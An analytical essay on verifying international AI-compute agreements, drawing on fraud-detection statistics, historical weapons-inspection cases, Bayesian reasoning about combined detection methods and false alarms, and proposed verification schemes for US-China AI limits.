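Investigators found about three times as much fraud among former clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. The best estimate of the share of corporate frauds that are detected is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent.

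The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures of fraud from the years before the collapse and found no sign that the clients were more dishonest. The method also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud. If it exposed only 80 percent, the usual detection rate would be 26 percent, so the 33 percent estimate is an upper bound. The estimate also varies with the definition of fraud, from 29 to 52 percent across four definitions. Most of the cases were allegations that companies settled out of court.

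The figure is useful mainly as a warning. Large public companies must publish accounts and pay auditors to check them, yet about two-thirds of their frauds go undetected. A secret laboratory faces no such routine checks, although foreign intelligence services may look much harder for it than for false accounts. Epoch AI's similar guess for chip smuggling drew partly on studies of this kind, so it is not independent confirmation of the figure.

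In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the same economists studied who had exposed the known cases. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part than the investors, auditors and financial regulators whose job seemed to be detecting fraud. Nuclear and biological cases are similar. Exiles, pathologists and suppliers of growth medium provided evidence that official monitoring had missed or could not obtain.

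Iraq after 1991 is the closest arms control has come to the Andersen experiment. Inspectors gained unusual access because Iraq had lost a war over Kuwait, and they found the biological weapons program as well as a nuclear one that routine IAEA inspections had missed. But Iraq is only one country, and it had just invaded its neighbor, so it is weak evidence of how many others are cheating. A treaty could produce better evidence by inspecting some sites at random, including sites that nobody suspects, and comparing the results with those of ordinary monitoring.

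### Finding out in time

Detection is timely if it comes early enough for other governments to prevent the harm. The IAEA bases its targets on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. Only one of the four cases would meet a comparable standard.

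| Case | Approximate start | First strong public warning | Confirmation | What the violator had by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons | 1973 | 1980 | 1992 | Weapons based on several diseases, and plants to mass-produce them |
| Iraqi weapons | 1985 | April 1995 | August 1995 | Filled bombs and warheads, ready by early 1991 |
| Natanz | 2001 | August 2002 | February 2003 | A partly built pilot plant |
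| CFC-11 | 2012 | May 2018 | 2018–2019 | Tens of thousands of tonnes of the gas, mostly in foam |

Natanz is the closest match for a large undeclared data center. Both take a year or more to build, need a lot of power and equipment, and are useless until much of the work is finished, so there is time to find them before they can be used. A forbidden training run inside a declared data center is more like Al Hakam. Inspectors knew the address and had walked through the building, but the owner lied about what it was for. Inspectors took four years to prove the lie, while a large training run can be over in about a month.

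The case of Iraq's growth medium resembles chip accounting because the evidence in both is a purchase too large for the declared use. Chips are better evidence because they don't get used up and each has a serial number. The CFC-11 case resembles training spread over many small sites, but scientists could measure the illegal factories' combined emissions from the other side of the world. Small data centers release only heat, which nobody can distinguish from the heat of other buildings. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the emissions total is the total number of chips made, if chip factories keep honest records.

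None of the four cases resembles a dozen people working in a small laboratory. Iraq's program was the smallest of the three weapons projects, and it still bought growth medium by the tonne. Small laboratories may be missing from the list because few governments have used them for secret weapons work, or because nobody has found the laboratories that were used. An accident like the one at Sverdlovsk might expose such a laboratory, but if the organism, unlike anthrax, spread from person to person, the accident could be worse than anything its staff were planning.

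Late discovery of the CFC-11 violation was still useful, because most of the harm would have come from continued production. Closing the factories stopped production, although foam already made with their CFC-11 will leak the gas for decades. A forbidden AI model is harder to deal with once training is finished, because the developer can copy the weights to another country in hours, and closing the data center would not remove the copies.

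## Combining weak evidence: detection odds, false alarms and project size

In all four historical cases, investigators had to combine the first warning with other evidence. A verifier looking for secret AI or weapons work would have to do the same, mostly with methods that often miss violations and sometimes point to innocent sites.

If three methods each catch 40 percent of violations and fail independently, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so together they catch about 78 percent. Harack and colleagues make the same calculation for a cheat who has a 20 percent chance of getting past one check and a 5 percent chance of getting past another, which gives a 1 percent chance of getting past both.

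Much of this gain disappears if the methods share a weakness. For example, a single security service could falsify customs records and power bills and frighten staff into silence in interviews, so all three methods could fail together. Assume that the service can hide half of all violations from every method. If each method catches 80 percent of the rest, it catches 40 percent of violations overall. Three such methods together catch about 50 percent, and adding more cannot raise the total above 50 percent.

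| Chance that the service hides a project from every method | One method catches | Three methods catch | Ten methods catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| 30% | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the last row the extra methods add nothing, because they all catch exactly the same projects.

To judge whether two methods are independent, a verifier can ask what a government would have to do to defeat both. One order from Beijing could change a Chinese customs file and a Chinese power bill, but not a foreign satellite image or the sales records of a factory in Taiwan. When methods share a weakness, another check can sometimes guard against it. Harack and colleagues give the example of chips that run tests on a private model and sign the results. A cheat with physical access might break into the chips, so inspectors would also monitor them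 from the factory onward.

Combining methods raises the chance of detection only if they cover the same violation. Suppose power meters catch 95 percent of forbidden training runs at declared data centers, while searches find 30 percent of secret ones. A cheat who knows this will build a secret data center, so the system catches about 30 percent, and better meters would not help. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part. They note one exception, in which a cheat splits forbidden work between a declared site and a secret one, staying below the limit at both. Setting each limit at half the amount that matters would deal with this.

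### False alarms

If analysts screen 10,000 buildings large enough to hold a forbidden data center, and only one building contains one, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will produce about 100 false alarms. Even if the test catches 90 percent of violations, a flagged building has less than a 1 percent chance of containing the forbidden data center.

The same test is far more useful on a building that analysts already suspect. Bayes' rule gives the new odds, meaning the chance of guilt divided by the chance of innocence:

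odds after a flag = odds before × (detection probability ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here a flag multiplies the odds by 90. A building with a 1 percent chance of guilt starts with odds of 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 90 to 99, a chance of about 48 percent. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the building, the chance rises to almost 99 percent. A building drawn from the list of 10,000 would need three flags to reach about the same chance.

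The second test is independent of the first only if innocent buildings that trigger the first are no more likely than other innocent buildings to trigger the second. An aluminum smelter, for example, could stand out in both power records and thermal images. Records of chip deliveries would be a better second test, because smelters don't buy AI chips.

Verifiers also have to decide how many flags justify an accusation. The next table uses the same three independent methods, which each catch 40 percent of violations, with an assumed false-alarm rate of 1 percent each.

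| Flags needed to raise an alarm | Violations caught | Innocent sites flagged out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 78% | 297 |
| At least two | 35% | 3 |
| All three | 6% | Almost none |

Requiring a second flag removes 99 percent of the false alarms but also more than half of the detections. A sensible verifier would match its response to the number of flags. One flag could justify a question to the government concerned, and two could justify a visit.

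Combining methods can also help an honest state show that it has no secret project. If a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is running one, and all three methods find nothing, that estimate falls to about 2 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance that the rival's security service can hide a project from all three methods, the estimate falls only to about 5 percent.

### The right to follow up

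A flag alone is rarely conclusive, so its value depends on what the verifier may do next. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

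A small number of visits is much more useful to a verifier who has good remote evidence. With 100 flagged buildings and no way to rank them, three visits would have about a 3 percent chance of reaching a guilty building on the list, and seven visits about a 7 percent chance, so the dispute over three or seven would hardly matter. If other evidence first cut the list to the three or four buildings with two flags, three visits would cover all or all but one of them.

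Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for dealing with ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides. It could then concentrate on the doubtful site, for example by sampling more of its chips and interviewing more of its staff. If doubt remained, it could demand checks that the agreement does not normally allow, or ask the state to switch off some of its data centers during the investigation. Other governments could also impose a partial penalty, to discourage a state from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. Investigations would also inconvenience honest states, giving them a reason to keep careful records.

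A right of entry can deter cheating even if nobody uses it, because a cheat must prepare the inside of the building for visitors who may arrive at short notice, as well as fool the sensors outside. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members may demand such a visit to any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done so. The threat of a visit may have deterred cheating, or governments may think a public accusation would do them too much harm, even when they have suspicions. If cheats believe the second explanation, the right deters very little. Governments could keep it credible by making a few routine visits every year.

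A right of entry is also hard to negotiate during a crisis. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

### Detecting a violation in time

No system catches every violation, so governments have to decide what is good enough. A practical standard is timely detection, which means detecting a violation early enough for others to prevent the harm. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the model.

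The time to detection plus the time to respond must therefore be shorter than the time to harm. If a project takes T months, governments need R months to respond, and verifiers have the same chance r of finding the project in any month, the chance of finding it in time is

1 − (1 − r)^(T − R)

Suppose a secret data center needs a year to build and a month to train a model. If verifiers have a 10 percent chance of detecting it each month and the response takes two months, they have 11 months to detect it in time and a 69 percent chance of doing so. If the developer instead uses a finished data center, the project takes only one month, so a two-month response would come too late even if detection were immediate. Stopping that run would require a fast detection method, such as a power meter that reacts within hours, and a response that governments had agreed on beforehand. Growing a large stock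 of a microbe can take only days or weeks, so a two-month response would also be too slow for that.

Baker and colleagues estimate that doubling the speed of most verification methods would roughly double their cost, and they see little point in saving hours if diplomats then need days to decide what to do. Harack and colleagues point out that a state may also want to delay revealing what its computers did, because old information is less useful to a rival. However, each month of delay leaves other states one month less to respond.

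How much risk to accept is a political decision. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a government should be if a perfect verification system covered 80 percent of a rival's computing hardware. If the rival had a million AI chips, the uncovered 200,000 could fill twenty clusters of 10,000 chips each. That might be tolerable under an agreement about the largest models, but not under a strict ban.

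Technical evidence narrows this argument but doesn't settle it. Daley describes an old dispute about whether a state could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was possible, at least in principle, but opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the explosion. Both sides relied on real physics, but each chose the assumptions that suited its policy.

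### Three combined schemes

Baker and colleagues have the most detailed plan for combining methods to check large-scale AI computing. Its six layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between them, sensors that measure side effects such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if states built it fully, should be able to check four claims by itself:

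- The declared computing took place as described.
- It followed the rules.
- The declared data centers did no other large-scale work.
- No large undeclared cluster exists.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspect sites as supplements rather than layers, because a determined state could get around them.

They conclude that states could eventually be confident in this system, but that cheats could probably defeat its three technical layers until much more research is done. Of the six layers, only national intelligence works without the watched state's cooperation.

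The three layers that rely on people could all fail at once if a project were staffed by a few loyal, closely watched people. Baker and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the layers "largely independent". But the technical and human layers strengthen each other. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally requires several approvals and that many employees would know about it. A state that sabotaged its chips to defeat the technical checks would therefore create more potential whistleblowers.

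Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions: training is spread over many sites, algorithms improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and an agreement has to cover that work too. Even so, they think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data center computing verifiable, which they are not today. Agreements to pool resources for a shared project are already verifiable. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify even after five years of work.

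Their scheme needs extensive access. Both sides would inspect the relevant hardware, monitor it continuously, and jointly build a neutral data center to run the tests. Satellites and spies would mainly check whether each side had declared everything. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on evidence from staff alone, which they consider too unreliable, whereas Baker and colleagues treat each method that relies on people as a possible full layer of verification. In the first years of an agreement, governments might have little choice but to rely on these methods alone, because they are the quickest to set up.

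The newest of the three schemes, dated November 24, 2026, is more cautious. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could turn broad aims into specific claims that each can check. They name oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The other two schemes contain methods that fit these labels, such as interviews, cryptographic commitments and monitored hardware. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and finding practical ones will take more research and testing. They look for arrangements that both countries would accept, so this scheme also depends on cooperation.

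If a state refused all access, most of the checks in these schemes would be impossible. Intelligence services could still look for undeclared data centers and recruit informants. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying and cyberattacks could reliably reveal everything a rival's data centers compute. Without access, governments could hope to enforce a limit on the number of very large data centers, but not detailed rules about what happens inside them.

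### The shrinking project

All of these schemes become less effective as better algorithms make forbidden projects smaller. If the amount needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 10,000 in about 2.1 years. The general formula is

years = ln(size today ÷ later size) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The true rate is uncertain and could rise as AI systems do more of the research. The table shows how soon a project of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach three breaking points, the sizes below which a detection method stops working.

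| Yearly fall in computing needed | 10,000, where remote searches become unreliable | 1,000, where the cooling resembles a hospital's | 16, the registration limit in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.8 years |

Chip accounting would also miss some chips made before an agreement. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay unmonitored. Waiting for them to wear out would help only a little. If 10,000 stayed hidden and a tenth of them failed each year, the remaining chips would be enough for the shrinking project after about 2.3 years, rather than 2.1 if none failed.

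Governments could try to stop the shrinking by restricting research on algorithms, but much of that research needs very few chips. Peter Barnett of MIRI studied how much computing developers used to develop the new ideas behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports that about half of these innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, which fit in one server, and about two-thirds needed fewer than 16. The draft treaty's limits on chips would therefore have blocked only around a third of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s.

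However, engineers at leading companies report that many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so they need bigger experiments to find out which ones are worth using. Scher also cites research in which several of the most important innovations had different benefits at small and large scales. A secret project might therefore collect dozens of promising ideas but be unable to tell which ones work at large scale.

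The draft treaty tries to exploit this. Inspectors would check that the code for every declared training run used only approved techniques. A secret project would then need unmonitored chips to test new ideas above the declaration threshold of 10^22 FLOP. This should slow research, but nobody has established by how much, because experts disagree about how much a shortage of computing holds back AI research.

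Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap. If governments needed more time to prepare, they could also limit chip production, at a high economic cost.

Microbiology projects are already small, so verifiers have no similar period in which they can rely on size. A dozen people in a few ordinary rooms may be enough. If each outward sign, such as purchases or missing publications, had a 5 percent chance of exposing a project, three independent signs would expose about 14 percent of such projects. Matching the 78 percent in the first example would take thirty such signs, far more than anyone has proposed. Visits to laboratories are therefore more important than visits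 to large data centers, but the failure of the BWC protocol showed that they are hard to negotiate.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, written for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them.

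Each government fears spying, as Coe and Vaynman described, so it restricts what the other may see. These restrictions leave doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley thinks AI will speed up this cycle. A verifier with better AI can detect more violations from the same data, but it can also learn more that it has no right to know. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. The watched state must also consider what future AI systems might extract from data that its rival stores today. It may therefore offer less data as the verifier gets better at using it.

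This account of how talks could fail is plausible, but it does not show that they must. Better analysis makes agreement harder only if the extra secrets it exposes matter more than the extra violations it catches, and Daley measures neither. To slow the cycle, he would have both sides test, before negotiating, what each monitoring method can detect and what it leaks, so that neither can invent a new technical objection whenever a deal is close.

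AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read code, messages and computing logs, question employees and enter data centers. Companies already record most of this for their own use, so the plan needs no new technology. Accounting for chips would help expose projects outside the known companies. The paper argues that inspectors would reveal little that rivals cannot already steal, because researchers often change jobs, companies are vulnerable to hackers, and foreign governments can bribe or threaten employees.

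If that is right, the fear that starts Daley's cycle is exaggerated, at least for commercial laboratories. The argument is weaker for military and intelligence work, which governments guard much more closely and which may run on the same chips. It also implies that inspectors would add less than AI Frontiers expects, because a government that can steal a company's secrets so easily could use the same spies to check whether the company is complying. Inspectors would still have one clear advantage, because a government can show their reports to other countries without exposing a spy.

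For sensitive sites, a technical reply is more promising. Lawfare argues that private tests like those Harack proposed could let the United States and China check each other without giving up their secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests how this might work in a data center. Devices on the network would record what the chips exchange and commit the operator to those records. Later, a separate computer with no outside connection would check a random sample. Better analysis of the sample could catch more cheating while still telling the verifier only whether the site had passed. Daley accepts that cryptography can limit what one test reveals, but doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this for a whole system against a determined state. Governments would also still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

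Governments may not have long to develop such a system. Scientists spent two decades testing methods for the later nuclear test ban, a pace Daley considers far too slow for AI. If the computing needed for a fixed capability kept falling threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only one in about ten and a half years, though nobody knows whether the fall could continue that long.
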